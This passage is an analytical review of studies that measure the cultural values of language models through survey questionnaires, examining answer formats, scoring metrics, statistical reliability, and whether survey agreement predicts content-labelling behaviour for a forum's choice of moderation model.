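The compass study had no national survey data to compare with, so it could show that the answers changed but not whether they moved closer to any country's. *Break the Checkbox* (Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou, 2025) made that comparison for Germany, Bangladesh and the United States. It used the ten questions of the Inglehart-Welzel map and Hofstede's 24 questions to test GPT-4o, GPT-4, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek-R1. Every prompt used cultural prompting, giving the model the role of a married, highly educated,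 upper-middle-class man of 52 from Berlin, Dhaka or New York.

Their closed format for the abortion question asked for a number from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable), and the reversed format swapped the ends of the scale. The forced open-ended format asked for the model's opinion on the statement "Abortion is always justifiable" and required a clear stance. The unconstrained format used the same statement but invited the model to answer freely.

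Reversing the scale alone changed some answers a lot. Answering as the man from Berlin, GPT-4o rated the importance of God in his life as 6 when 10 meant "very important". When 10 meant "not at all important", it answered 8, which is equivalent to 3 on the original scale.

Kabir and colleagues conclude that models show stronger cultural alignment when their answers are not forced. The table shows the paper's World Values Survey scores for English prompts, averaged over the five models. Each cell gives the exact-match score, then the partial-credit score, both out of 100.

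| Country | Closed | Reversed | Forced open-ended | Unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 44.0 / 69.2 | 34.0 / 70.9 | 28.0 / 60.4 | 32.0 / 72.4 |
| Bangladesh | 52.0 / 72.8 | 44.0 / 72.9 | 46.0 / 77.6 | 48.0 / 71.6 |
| United States | 34.0 / 58.6 | 28.0 / 55.1 | 38.0 / 68.8 | 40.0 / 66.8 |
| All three | 43.3 / 66.8 | 35.3 / 66.3 | 37.3 / 68.9 | 40.0 / 70.3 |

The closed format did best overall when answers were scored by exact match. It ranked first alone in six of the 15 model-country combinations and tied for first in five more. When answers were scored by partial credit, it ranked first in only two, and one of the open formats ranked first in ten.

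These gaps are small for a test of ten questions. Each question is worth 10 points of a model's exact-match score, so the closed format's overall lead of 3.3 points over the unconstrained one amounts to a third of a question per model. The researchers also sampled at temperature 0.7, which adds chance variation. The two open formats also differ from each other. Forced open-ended answers had the highest partial credit for Bangladesh and by far the lowest for Germany.

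The open formats may do better on partial credit because free-text answers tend to be hedged. If a coder scores a balanced essay on abortion as a 5 on the 1-to-10 scale, that score is at most five of the nine possible steps from any country's answer, so it gets at least 0.44 in partial credit. A score of 1 or 10 can get none. A model that writes balanced essays would therefore get moderate partial credit for every country but few exact matches. This explanation fits the German results but not the American ones, where both open formats did better than the closed one on both measures.

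The German prompts provide the best evidence for the paper's conclusion. The unconstrained format raised partial credit for all five models on these prompts, from an average of 63.4 to 79.3, and Llama 3.3 went from 51.1 to 86.7. Reversing the closed scale accounts for part of that gain, since it raised the average to 70.5 without any free text.

The Bengali scores in the September 2025 preprint almost certainly contain a copying error. For all five models and both measures, the scores for Bangladesh under the reversed, forced open-ended and unconstrained formats repeat the English scores for the closed, reversed and forced open-ended formats, shifted by one column. The researchers also treat English as the native language of the United States, so the table repeats the same United States scores in its English and native-language halves. The headline result for native-language prompts is that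 the closed format did best in about 20% of cases by exact match and 13.3% by partial credit, but only the German data behind it are both new and trustworthy.

### Changing the format can change the choice of model

A choice among models depends on whether the formats rank them in the same order, and in these data they often don't.

For Bangladesh, with English prompts and partial credit, GPT-4o ranked first of the five models in the closed format (85.0) and last in the unconstrained one (61.6). DeepSeek-R1 moved from second to first and Mistral Large 2 from last to third. The rank correlation between the two rankings is −0.10. The top model also changed for the other two countries, from DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-4 for Germany and from GPT-4 to Llama 3.3 for the United States.

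Some of this reshuffling must be noise, since there were only five models and ten questions. In the unconstrained format, all five models scored between 68 and 76 for Germany, so their order there means little. GPT-4o's 23-point drop for Bangladesh is less likely to be noise. If the forum had used a questionnaire like this to shortlist models, it could have picked or dropped GPT-4o depending on whether it allowed free-text answers.

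### Hofstede's questions

For the other questionnaire, Kabir and colleagues ranked the six cultural dimensions by the model's scores and by the country's, then correlated the two rankings. An open format gave the highest correlation in two thirds of cases, and every correlation they mark as statistically significant came from an open format.

Only three of the significant correlations are distinct, because the American results appear twice. The researchers calculated about 100 correlations, each from just six pairs of ranks, and a few would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance alone. The American results are still fairly consistent, with forced open-ended correlations between 0.66 and 0.89 and closed ones between 0.09 and 0.49. The German correlations are low in every format, and nine of the ten open-ended correlations for Bangladesh with Bengali prompts are negative.

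A second analysis took one dimension at a time and correlated the model's ranking of the three countries with the real one. The researchers mark every perfect correlation as significant, but there are only six ways to rank three countries, so random scores would give a perfect match about one time in six. Chance alone would therefore produce about ten perfect matches in 60 correlations. The closed and reversed formats together had seven in 60, while the open formats had 14 in 60. This is weak evidence in favour of free text, since the five models' results are not independent of one another.

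### The questions changed along with the format

The open formats replaced each survey question with a statement, usually an extreme one. Disagreeing that abortion is "always justifiable" is compatible with every survey answer from 1 to 9, including the 8 that someone who thinks it is justifiable in most cases would give. For homosexuality, the statement was that it is "never justifiable", so a model that tends to disagree with statements would look conservative about abortion and liberal about homosexuality. The compass results suggest that some models do tend to disagree when they answer in free text.

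The people the question is about changed too. The survey asks how important God is in *your* life, while the statement reads "God is very important in our lives." The paper's illustration of Hofstede's questions asks for an opinion on whether pleasant colleagues are of utmost importance "for the Germans". A model could agree with that because it has read about Germans, even if it would answer differently in the role of one. The full list of prompts leaves out the words "for the Germans", so it isn't clear which version the models received.

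A cleaner comparison would keep the survey's question and remove only the answer options, for example by asking "How justifiable do you think abortion is?" and letting the model answer in its own words. When the wording changes too, a higher score in the open formats could come from the free-text answers, the new wording or both.

### Turning free text into a score

Researchers still have to place each essay on the survey's scale. Kabir and colleagues gave GPT-4o the closed question and the free-text response and told it to return the number of the best-fitting option, or 0 if none fitted. The first two authors checked 200 responses by hand, without knowing which model had written them, and found GPT-4o's coding 95.7% accurate. On another 100 responses, its codes agreed with those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected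 by chance.

This is good agreement, but the human and machine codes differed mostly on God, homosexuality and abortion, where the coder has ten options and the essays hedge the most. The researchers noticed that GPT-4o readily gave such essays a number, while people struggled to. An essay can therefore receive a precise code even though it states no precise position.

The coding step is also a multiple-choice question put to a language model, so the order of the options could affect the coder as it affects models answering closed surveys. The effect should be weaker, because an essay that clearly takes a side leaves little to interpret. GPT-4o also coded its own essays as well as the other models'. The agreement with Claude makes a large bias in its own favour unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one.

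### Are non-answers a sign of culture or of safety training?

Some free-text responses didn't fit any of the answer options. These made up 4.75% of forced open-ended responses and 5.25% of unconstrained ones for Germany, 5% and 7% for the United States, and none for Bangladesh. The models mostly avoided questions about God and abortion, for instance by writing that abortion should be left to the woman, her doctor and her loved ones.

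Kabir and colleagues think this reflects culture. Germany and the United States lie towards the self-expression side of the map, where people value individual choice, so an answer that leaves the matter to the individual would suit them. To test this, they added the Philippines, which lies near Bangladesh on the map, and again found no non-answers.

Another explanation is safety training, in which developers teach chat models to avoid taking sides on contested subjects. Nearly all the non-answers that Röttger and colleagues collected in 2024 stressed that the model could not hold an opinion, and Kabir and colleagues quote the same kind of sentence as typical of their own unclassifiable responses. A model that is asked to answer as a 52-year-old man from Berlin and begins with "As an AI" has stepped out of the role. Its reply is little evidence of Germans' views, since the Germans surveyed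 did answer these questions.

Safety training alone doesn't explain the difference between countries, though, since the same models gave firm answers for Bangladesh. Perhaps a model keeps to the role when the role suggests an obvious answer, such as a Bangladeshi man's views on God, and otherwise stays neutral, as it was trained to. The non-answers would then depend on both training and what the model has learned about each country. Researchers could test this by asking about a subject that divides Bangladeshis but not Germans. They could also check whether German respondents skipped the questions on God and abortion more often than Bangladeshis did.

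The model's score for Germany also depends on whether the answer that leaves the decision to the woman counts as a miss or as "usually justifiable", just as scores in closed surveys depend on how refusals are counted.

### Adding a neutral option

Multiple-choice questions can also include a neutral option, which lets a model decline to take sides. Khan and colleagues tested how such an option affects a well-known claim in *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues. That paper had models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving a number of lives in one country or another. It used the choices to estimate how the value of an outcome grows with the number of lives, and then how many lives in one country the model would trade for one in another. For GPT-4o, it reported that lives in the United States counted for less than lives in China, which counted for less than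 lives in Pakistan.

Khan's group asked GPT-4o whether it would rather save a person from country A or a person from country B, using all pairs of the same 11 countries in both orders. On a four-point scale without a midpoint, the answers produced a ranking of countries, as in the original study. On a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, GPT-4o chose the midpoint in every comparison, so all 11 countries scored 0.50.

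Khan and colleagues take this as evidence that the ranking was largely a product of the forced choice. But "no preference" could also be a trained reflex that hides a real tendency. Their experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it always compared one life with one life. If GPT-4o values lives equally and uses the country only to break ties, it should choose two Americans over one Pakistani, with or without a "no preference" midpoint. If it still chose "no preference" there, that answer would look like a reflex. The original study varied the number of lives but offered no midpoint. Khan and colleagues also point out that they averaged ratings instead of estimating exchange rates, so they repeated the broad finding but not the method. They tested only GPT-4o.

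A survey without a midpoint can make indifference look like an opinion. If the model would otherwise choose the midpoint, even a weak association with one of the options could determine which country it resembles on that question.

### Free-text advice from newer models

In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash give advice on ten personal dilemmas instead of answering a questionnaire. The dilemmas included whether to accept an arranged marriage and whether to take a job abroad and leave ageing parents behind. The prompts covered ten countries, sometimes naming the user's country and sometimes using its language. Two other language models scored the 840 responses from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist), and the author compared the average with each country's figure from a related World Values Survey question.

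The advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than the survey figures, with the largest gap for Nigeria (1.85). Japan was the only country where the advice was less individualist (by 0.43), which the author attributes to outdated stereotypes in the training data. All three models leaned individualist overall, so newer models' advice seems to show a lean similar to the one Tao and colleagues found in older models' survey answers.

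The sizes of these gaps are doubtful because of how the study scaled the survey data. China's figure for attitudes to authority is exactly 1.00 and Mexico's is exactly 5.00. The author says these averages fall at the ends of the survey's answer scale, which would require practically every respondent to have chosen the same extreme option. More likely, the calculation stretched the differences between countries to fill the scale. Japan's figure is 5.00 for four of the ten dilemmas. No advice can score higher than 5, so the gap on those four could only be zero or negative, and part of the Japanese exception therefore comes from the method.

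The scoring was also probably noisier than in Kabir's coding task. The two judges' scores correlated at only 0.575. If the judges' errors are independent, averaging the two scores gives a reliability of about 0.73, which is adequate for comparing groups of responses but not for judging single responses.

Some findings do not depend on the survey figures. When English prompts named the user's country, the advice scored 3.05 for India and 4.40 for Germany, so the models adjusted their advice considerably to the user's country. The study gave its models no questionnaire, so it can't show whether their survey answers would have predicted this advice. Other studies have measured both in the same models.

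### A label is also a forced choice

Röttger and colleagues recommend testing models in the way people will actually use them. This favours free text for a chatbot that gives advice, but closed questions for the Egyptian forum, where a moderation model must usually label each post "hate" or "not hate". A model that hedges about religion in free text will still have to label a joke about a religious minority, and the weak tendencies that appear under a forced choice might then decide the label.

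Open-ended answers could therefore reflect how a model talks more faithfully than multiple-choice answers do, but still predict its labels less accurately. Neither Röttger's group nor Kabir's had its models label anything, so we can't tell from their results which format predicts labels better.

A shared multiple-choice format can also make survey answers and labels correlate for reasons unrelated to values. Suppose some models tend to pick the last option more than others do. If "very important" is the last answer to a question about how important God is, and "hate" is the last label offered for a post, those models will tend to choose both more often. Anyone testing whether closed surveys predict labels would have to vary the order of the options in both tasks.

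The forum can also change the format of the task by adding an "unsure" label that sends a post to a human moderator, so the model no longer has to choose. When Khan's group gave GPT-4o a midpoint, it went from ranking countries to showing no preference, and a labelling model might similarly choose "unsure" for religious posts. The company could not use a survey without a midpoint to predict how many posts its moderators would then have to read.

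## Statistical limits on what survey agreement can predict

Even after settling on an option order, wording and answer format, the company that runs the forum would be choosing a model by a single agreement score, which can be high for reasons unrelated to a country's values.

### Models that split their answers evenly

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) tested 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, on 25 questions from the American Community Survey. The US Census Bureau uses this annual survey to collect facts such as people's sex, schooling and health insurance. The researchers recorded the probability each model gave to each answer letter, then averaged over different answer orders to correct for position and label bias.

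One of their example questions is whether a person has given birth in the past year. With "yes" as option A, the model assigns a probability of 0.82 to A and 0.11 to B. With "no" as option A, it assigns 0.80 to A and 0.15 to B. The model mainly preferred the letter A, so rescaling each pair to add up to 1 and averaging the results gives "yes" 52%, although most people in the census answered "no".

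Base models, which have not yet been trained as chat assistants, split their answers nearly evenly on every question after this correction, whatever their size. Such a model's score for a country depends only on how evenly that country's respondents split. In the example below, 90% of people in country A agree with a statement, compared with 45% in country B. The scores use the Jensen-Shannon distance, as Durmus and colleagues did.

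| Model's answer | Similarity to country A (90% agree) | Similarity to country B (45% agree) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% agree | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| 60% agree | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| 100% agree | 0.77 | 0.41 |

The model in the second row leans towards agreement, as people in country A do, but it scores much higher for country B, where most people disagree.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern across US states, and in opinion questions from US polls and GlobalOpinionQA. The more evenly a group's answers were spread, the better the models seemed to represent it. This may explain why Santurkar and colleagues (2023) found base models closest to Americans who were moderate, on lower incomes, or Protestant or Catholic. These groups gave the most evenly spread answers in those polls. By the same logic, a model could score badly for Egypt simply because Egyptians largely agree with one another.

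The study also gives little support for comparing models for one country, as the forum is doing. Most of the differences between models disappeared after the correction, so a ranking by uncorrected scores would mainly have reflected how strongly each model was biased toward certain letters.

The census questions are an odd test because the prompt doesn't describe the person, which makes 50% a sensible answer to a question about their sex. Opinion questions avoid this problem and gave similar results, though the researchers ran them only on models with public weights, up to Llama 3 70B.

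### Newer chat models vary too little

The chat models in the study spread their answers less evenly than the base models, but their answers were not generally closer to the census. GPT-4 came closest, though its answers were nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

Later studies mostly find too little variation in models' answers. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) drew ten answers to each of 200 factual questions from two versions of Qwen3-14B. The base version gave an average of 9.3 distinct answers per question, and the chat version gave 3.6. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), 37 models filled in questionnaires about work, and the median model's answers varied about half as much as people's. *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) found that GPT-3.5 Turbo failed most often on the questions that divided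 people most, where a model that spread its answers evenly across the options should do best.

*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) provides the best evidence on how consistently current models answer a values survey. The study put questions from the European Social Survey to ten models or model settings and asked each question 20 times. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer every time on 77% of the questions and GPT-5.5 on 54%. DeepSeek V4 did so on only 15%, but about three quarters of its answers matched its most common answer to each question. The option order never changed, so position bias could account for some of this consistency. Even so, answers split almost evenly between options no longer seem to be the main problem.

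Concentrated answers distort the score in another way. In the last row of the table, the model that always agrees scores much closer to country A, where most people also agree. If it always disagreed, its similarity to country A would fall to 0.13, while its similarity to country B would be 0.48. Switching the model's answer therefore changes the score far more for a country where most people share an opinion.

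Answers in the middle of the scale also earn guaranteed partial credit, at least 0.6 on a five-point scale under the formula that Wightman and colleagues used. They report that Mistral Large and a Claude Opus model tend towards the middle, although they give the Opus version as 4.7 in the main text and 4.6 in the appendix. These three models had the highest overall scores (0.745 for Opus 4.7, 0.708 for Mistral Large and 0.703 for Opus 4.6).

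The researchers calculated the score of a hypothetical model that always chose the midpoint. They concluded that a tendency to choose the midpoint could not explain most of the differences between social groups, but they did not adjust the ranking of models for it. The forum could make that adjustment by scoring two dummy models for Egypt, one that always picks the middle and one that answers at random. If a real model scores only slightly higher than these two, its answers contain little information about Egyptian values.

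### Metrics that rank the models differently

*On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) compared two common metrics on 143 World Values Survey questions. The mean squared difference compares the model's answers with the country's average answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. The Kullback-Leibler divergence compares the full distributions of answers. If half a country answers 1 on a 10-point scale and the other half answers 10, a model that always answers 5 or 6 does very well on mean squared difference but very badly on Kullback-Leibler divergence.

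The two metrics correlated at 0.465 across all languages and countries, but the correlation was 0.832 for Mistral 7B and 0.276 for Llama 3 8B. Results also depended on whether the model sampled its words, as chatbots usually do, or always took the most probable one (greedy decoding). The table gives the distances from US respondents when the models reasoned step by step before answering, with smaller numbers meaning closer agreement.

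| Model | Squared difference, sampling | Kullback-Leibler, sampling | Squared difference, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.022 | 0.26 | 0.188 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.059 | 1.47 | 0.088 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.062 | 1.13 | 0.199 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 0.125 | 0.97 | 0.130 |

The models' ranking depends on both the distance measure and the decoding method. With sampling, Llama 3 ranks second by squared difference and last by Kullback-Leibler divergence, while EuroLLM does the reverse. Switching to greedy decoding moves Mistral from first to third by squared difference. For comparison, the squared difference is 0.009 between the United States and Britain and 0.069 between Germany and Iran. Mistral's distance from Americans is either about a third of the gap between Germany and Iran or nearly three times that gap, depending on whether its answers are sampled or decoded greedily.

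All four are small models that newer ones have replaced, but using too few runs is a problem for any model. Libovický found that the squared difference needed about 100 runs to stabilize and the Kullback-Leibler divergence needed several hundred. Most earlier studies used one to ten.

*A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) describes another such disagreement, using surveys of security experts. Models agreed well with the experts on a Jensen-Shannon score but much less well on a chi-square score, because they gave too much probability to options that experts rarely chose. The chi-square statistic divides each squared gap between the model and human shares by the human share, so gaps on rare options count heavily. If 1% of people choose an option and the model gives it 10%, the chi-square score, 1/(1 + χ²), is 0.55, while a score based on the Jensen-Shannon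 distance is 0.82.

There is no general reason to prefer one of these metrics for choosing a labelling model. The forum needs the metric that best tracks agreement with Egyptian labels, and it needs some Egyptian labels to find out which one that is.

### Matching each question but not the pattern across questions

All of these metrics treat questions separately, but people's answers to different questions are often correlated. In Libovický's example, people who want religion to play a stronger role in society are more likely to say that mothers of young children should stay at home.

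A model can match a country's rate of agreement with each survey statement without reproducing the correlation between the answers. For example, suppose half the people in a country agree with each of two statements. If 40% agree with both, 40% with neither and 10% with each one alone, the correlation is 0.6. A model that agrees with each statement half the time, independently, matches both rates, but its correlation is 0. A model that agrees with both statements in half its runs and with neither in the rest also matches both rates, but its correlation is 1.

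Self-correlation distance measures this kind of mismatch. The researcher correlates every pair of questions across human respondents, does the same across repeated runs of the model, and compares the two tables of correlations:

D = √[Σ (r_model(i, j) − r_human(i, j))²]

The sum runs over all pairs of questions i and j. The published values appear to be on a smaller scale than this sum would produce, so it is best to compare them with the distances between countries, which ranged from 0.64 (China and Iran) to 0.95 (the United States and Iran). The distances between models and people ranged from about 1.1 to 2.1. Mistral had the best scores on both ordinary metrics when it reasoned and sampled, but its self-correlation distance from Americans was 1.62, compared with 1.29 for Llama 3.

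Part of this gap may come from the procedure. Each run put all the questions to the model in one conversation, so the model could see its earlier answers and stay consistent with them. Comparing runs of one model with different people is also questionable. Still, *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), a later study with newer models, also found that model answers were more coherent than people's. The average correlation between questionnaire items was 0.36 for the median text-generating model and 0.22 for people.

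The forum hopes to infer unseen behaviour from a few survey answers. Among Egyptians, a person's view on God helps predict their view on family life, but the same answer from a model may not predict the model's answers about family life in the same way.

### From a few dimensions to the rest

Khan and colleagues tested extrapolation with Hofstede's questionnaire. They divided 65 countries among five models, 13 each, and had each model answer as a typical person from each of its countries. An algorithm then grouped the countries by their scores on all six cultural dimensions. They repeated the grouping with every smaller set of dimensions and compared the results using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement.

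Groupings based on one or two dimensions agreed with the full grouping hardly better than chance. The agreement index rose above 0.8 when the groupings used most of the dimensions. The human data showed much the same pattern, so the result isn't evidence of a defect specific to models. Hofstede's dimensions are meant to capture different aspects of culture, so we have little reason to expect one of them to predict the other five.

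The design also limits what the test can show. The full grouping includes the dimensions in the smaller set, so agreement has to rise as the set grows, even if no dimension predicts another. Each country's answers came from only one model, so differences between countries are mixed with differences between models. The index also compares groups of countries, while the forum needs to know whether a model that agrees with Egyptians on some questions also agrees with them on others. A closer test would be to score every model on half the questions and check whether the ranking held on the other half.

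### Models that answer as people from a country

The same researchers tested cultural prompting with the GlobalOpinionQA questions and the 15 countries from their option-order experiment, which did not include Egypt. They represented each set of answers as a list of numbers and measured the straight-line distance between lists. With a prompt adapted from AlKhamissi and colleagues, models were on average 6.14 times as far from the countries as the countries were from one another. The ratio fell to 1.94 with a prompt optimised by software that used human answers to half the questions as examples. The lowest ratios for any single model were 5.66 with the first prompt and 1.38 with the second.

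Khan and colleagues conclude that people from other countries represent a country better than a model does. But GlobalOpinionQA contains only each country's distribution of answers, not individual responses, so the human lists are presumably national averages. Averages vary less than individuals because individual differences cancel out. If the standard deviation on a question is 0.114 between country averages and 0.3 between people within a country, a randomly chosen person would be about 2.1 times as far from the country averages as those averages are from one another, so a ratio of 1.94 would be no worse than a real person's.

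The ratio of 6.14 is harder to interpret, because on the same assumptions it would mean that models missed by nearly the whole length of the scale on every question. The national averages probably lie closer together than the example assumes, in which case a real person's ratio would be higher as well. The experiment shows that the prompt makes a large difference, but not whether the model with the lowest ratio would also be the best labeller for any of the countries.

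### How much of a score comes from the country

A national score also does not show how much people within a country differ. Wightman and colleagues calculated each model's agreement with each of 50,116 respondents surveyed in 29 European countries and Israel in 2023 and 2024. They then tried to predict these scores from the respondent's country, from 15 social traits such as education, income and religion, or from both.

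Country alone explained between 7.3% (for Mistral Large) and 27.8% (for Claude Opus 4.6) of the variation between people's scores. For every model, country explained about as much as the 15 traits combined, or more. Country and traits together explained between 27.8% (for DeepSeek V4) and 42.8% (for Claude Opus 4.7), leaving more than half of the variation unexplained for every model. Some of the unexplained variation is noise, since each person's score is based on at most 45 questions.

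The gaps between countries hardly shrank when the researchers reweighted the samples to give every country a similar social make-up, so country is not just a proxy for the kinds of people who live there. The choice of questions mattered more. On 21 questions about personal values, such as how important it is to be rich or to follow traditions, country explained a much smaller share for the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models.

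The forum's users are probably younger and better educated than the average Egyptian, so an accurate national score could still misjudge how well a model agrees with them. In the European data, agreement scores differed by 0.090 between Sweden and Bulgaria, and by 0.051 between Protestants and the lowest-scoring religious groups, Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians. Most of these gaps ran in the same direction for all the models, so they might not affect which model is chosen. Age was an exception, because some models agreed better with younger people and others with older ones. Whether such traits also affect how people label posts is a separate question.

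### How noise hides a real relation

Suppose the forum did obtain Egyptian labels and tested 16 models. It could then correlate their survey scores for Egypt with their agreement with the labels. Noise in either measurement would pull that correlation towards zero:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of survey score × reliability of label agreement)

Reliability here means the share of the variation between models that reflects real differences. If the true correlation is 0.6 and the two measures have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the expected observed correlation is 0.6 × √0.40, or about 0.38. With the same reliabilities, a true correlation of 1 would be observed as about 0.63.

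A reliability of 0.5 means that noise contributes as much variation as the real differences between models. That is quite possible when the candidates' survey scores are within a few points of one another, because prompt wording and option order also affect the scores. Measured agreement with annotators is noisy too. If a model agrees with annotators on 80% of posts, a test on 300 posts has a standard error of 2.3 percentage points. When the models' real agreement rates have a standard deviation of 3 points, the reliability is about 0.63 with 300 posts and 0.85 with 1,000. These reliabilities are slightly too low, because all the models label the same posts and therefore share some of the sampling error.

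Averaging over four prompts with independent noise would raise the survey's reliability from 0.5 to 0.8 and the expected correlation from 0.38 to 0.48. Researchers can also estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed one by the square root in the formula. This estimate is poor when the reliabilities are uncertain, and it can exceed 1.

The formula also assumes that errors in the two measurements are unrelated, which would not hold if the models' tendency to choose the last option affected both measurements.

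### When the models score alike

A correlation also shrinks when the models barely differ in what the survey measures. People's height predicts success at basketball much better in the general population than among professional players, who are nearly all tall. Statisticians call this range restriction. If the true correlation is 0.6 across a varied set of models, and the forum's candidates have only half that set's spread in real survey scores, the correlation among the candidates is

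0.6 × 0.5 / √(1 − 0.6² + 0.6² × 0.5²) = 0.35

This assumes a straight-line relation with the same scatter throughout. The real differences shrink but the noise does not, so the survey's reliability falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and the label agreement's from 0.80 to about 0.74. The forum would then expect an observed correlation of only 0.14.

Published scores tend to cluster. Wightman and colleagues report six scores between 0.58 and 0.61 and four between 0.70 and 0.75, and the higher four belong to three Claude models and Mistral Large. A correlation across these ten models would mostly reflect the difference between the two clusters, so anything else that sets Claude models apart could produce it. Adding very old or weak models would widen the range but create a similar problem, since stronger models may be better at both imitating survey respondents and labelling posts. A high correlation across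 such a panel would not help the forum choose between two good candidates.

### What 16 models can show

With 16 models, an observed correlation of 0 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.5 to 0.5. Correcting for reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8 in the two measures raises the upper end to nearly 0.8. A study of this size could therefore find no correlation even if the true relation were strong.

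A study with 16 models would have only about a 30% chance of finding a statistically significant correlation when the true correlation of 0.6 appears as 0.38. It would need about 52 models to raise that chance to 80%. These calculations treat the models as independent, but many come from the same developer or share training data, so 16 models usually provide less information than 16 independent ones would. Testing the same 16 models in more countries adds data points but does not increase the number of models.

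A weak result leaves open whether the scores predict labelling, but it isn't evidence in their favour, and the forum still has to choose using the noisy score it has. If both measures follow a normal distribution, with a true correlation of 0.6 and a survey reliability of 0.5, the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen models would be the better labeller about 64% of the time. A noise-free score would raise that to 70%, and choosing at random would give 50%.

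## Whether people's survey values predict how they label

The sample-size calculations above assumed a true correlation of 0.6 between models' survey scores and their labelling. Studies of human annotators give some idea of whether that is realistic. If people's values barely predict how they label posts, a weak correlation in models would not be unusual, but it would still be of little use to the forum.

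### Moral values and offensive comments in 21 countries

For *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2023), Davani, Díaz and colleagues recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries, including 225 in Egypt, and grouped the countries into eight regions. Each person rated how offensive they found 35 English comments, on a five-point scale starting at 0. The comments came from a pool weighted towards ambiguous cases and mentions of gender, sexual orientation or religion.

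Afterwards, everyone filled in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Its 36 statements give each person a score from 1 to 5 on six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality, authority, loyalty and purity. Care is about sparing others emotional and physical harm, and purity is about avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination.

Average ratings ranged from 0.80 in Oceania and the "Sinosphere" (China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam) to 1.19 in the Arab countries, and 25 of the 28 pairs of regions differed significantly. But differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variance in ratings, while country accounted for only 2.9% and region for another 0.7%. Even perfect knowledge of a country's values could therefore explain less than 4% of the variation in single ratings. It could explain much more of the variation in national averages, because individual differences largely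 cancel out when ratings are averaged.

### How much of the regional difference runs through values

Davani's group used a mediation analysis to test whether moral values help explain why regions rate comments differently. It has three steps:

1. Check that ratings differ between regions.
2. Check that the proposed mediator, such as people's care scores, also differs between regions.
3. Predict ratings from region and care scores together, and estimate how much of the regional difference runs through care.

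The estimate in the last step is roughly the difference in average care scores between two regions multiplied by the effect of care on ratings. For example, if people in one region score 0.25 points higher on care, and each point of care adds 0.14 to a rating, then care accounts for 0.035 points of the difference in ratings.

All six moral concerns differed between regions, but only care and purity were significant mediators, with estimated effects of −0.034 for care and −0.007 for purity. The paper doesn't specify which regions these figures compare, so the minus signs are hard to interpret. Both effects are small. The larger one is about 9% of the widest gap between regions, which was 0.39 points.

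A mediation analysis also can't show that values cause ratings, because people who care more about others may differ in other ways that affect how they rate comments. The participants answered the questionnaire after reading 35 often unpleasant comments, which might have changed their answers.

The relation between values and ratings varied by region. It was strongest in the Arab countries, which is encouraging for the Egyptian forum, but it was reversed in the Sinosphere, where people with higher care scores rated comments as less offensive. The researchers think unusual data from China may explain the reversal.

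### Individual concerns and country averages

Davani and colleagues then split each person's care score into their country's average and their own deviation from it. For example, a person who scores 4.5 in a country that averages 4.0 has a deviation of 0.5. They did the same for purity, and estimated how much one point of each part added to a person's ratings.

| Moral concern | One point above the country's average | One point higher country average |
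|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.14 (p < 0.001) | 0.27 (p = 0.087) |
| Purity | 0.05 (p < 0.001) | 0.05 (p = 0.530) |

They conclude that individual concerns matter more than country averages, because only the individual effects were significant. However, the estimated effect of country-level care is nearly twice as large as the individual one, though it is very uncertain because it rests on 21 countries rather than 4,309 people. Its 95% confidence interval, calculated from the p-value, is roughly −0.04 to 0.58, so country averages could matter more than individual deviations, or not at all.

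The individual effect is better established but weak. Ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.3. Even if care scores within a country had a standard deviation of one point, which is probably too high, care would explain only about 1% of the variance in single ratings. It would explain about 3% of the stable differences in how severely people rate comments, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.17.

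The researchers also compared countries' ratings with Hofstede's dimensions. Countries that scored higher on uncertainty avoidance (discomfort with ambiguity), individualism, femininity or short-term orientation rated comments as more offensive, while power distance and indulgence made no significant difference. With so few countries, a single country can change such results. Cultural similarity to the United States was not significantly related to ratings when China was included (p = 0.18), but it was when the researchers excluded China (p = 0.005).

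### Grouping annotators by their moral values

If values shape labelling, people with similar values should label alike. Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) tested this on the same annotators in *D3CODE*. They used an algorithm to sort the annotators into six clusters by their moral scores, regardless of where they lived.

Each cluster included people from different regions, but membership was still related to region. The people who agreed most with all the moral statements came mostly from India and Singapore, Sub-Saharan Africa and the Arab countries. Those who agreed least formed the smallest cluster and came mostly from Western Europe, Oceania and the Sinosphere.

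For each group, the researchers divided the agreement among its members by their agreement with outsiders. A ratio above 1 means that members label more like each other than like everyone else. Ratios ranged from 0.75 to 1.46 across the six moral clusters and from 1.00 to 1.36 across the eight regions. After a correction for multiple tests, the ratio was significantly above 1 for three regions (North America, Sub-Saharan Africa and Western Europe) but only one moral cluster. Region therefore predicted who labels alike more reliably than moral cluster did, although agreement within every group was low, at no more than 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

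The cluster that agreed least with the moral statements had the ratio of 0.75, so its members agreed with outsiders more than with one another. This may be because the clusters partly reflect how people use a rating scale. Someone who agrees with every statement may hold strong moral views or may just tend to agree, and people who agree with few may have little in common with one another. Models' survey answers have a similar problem.

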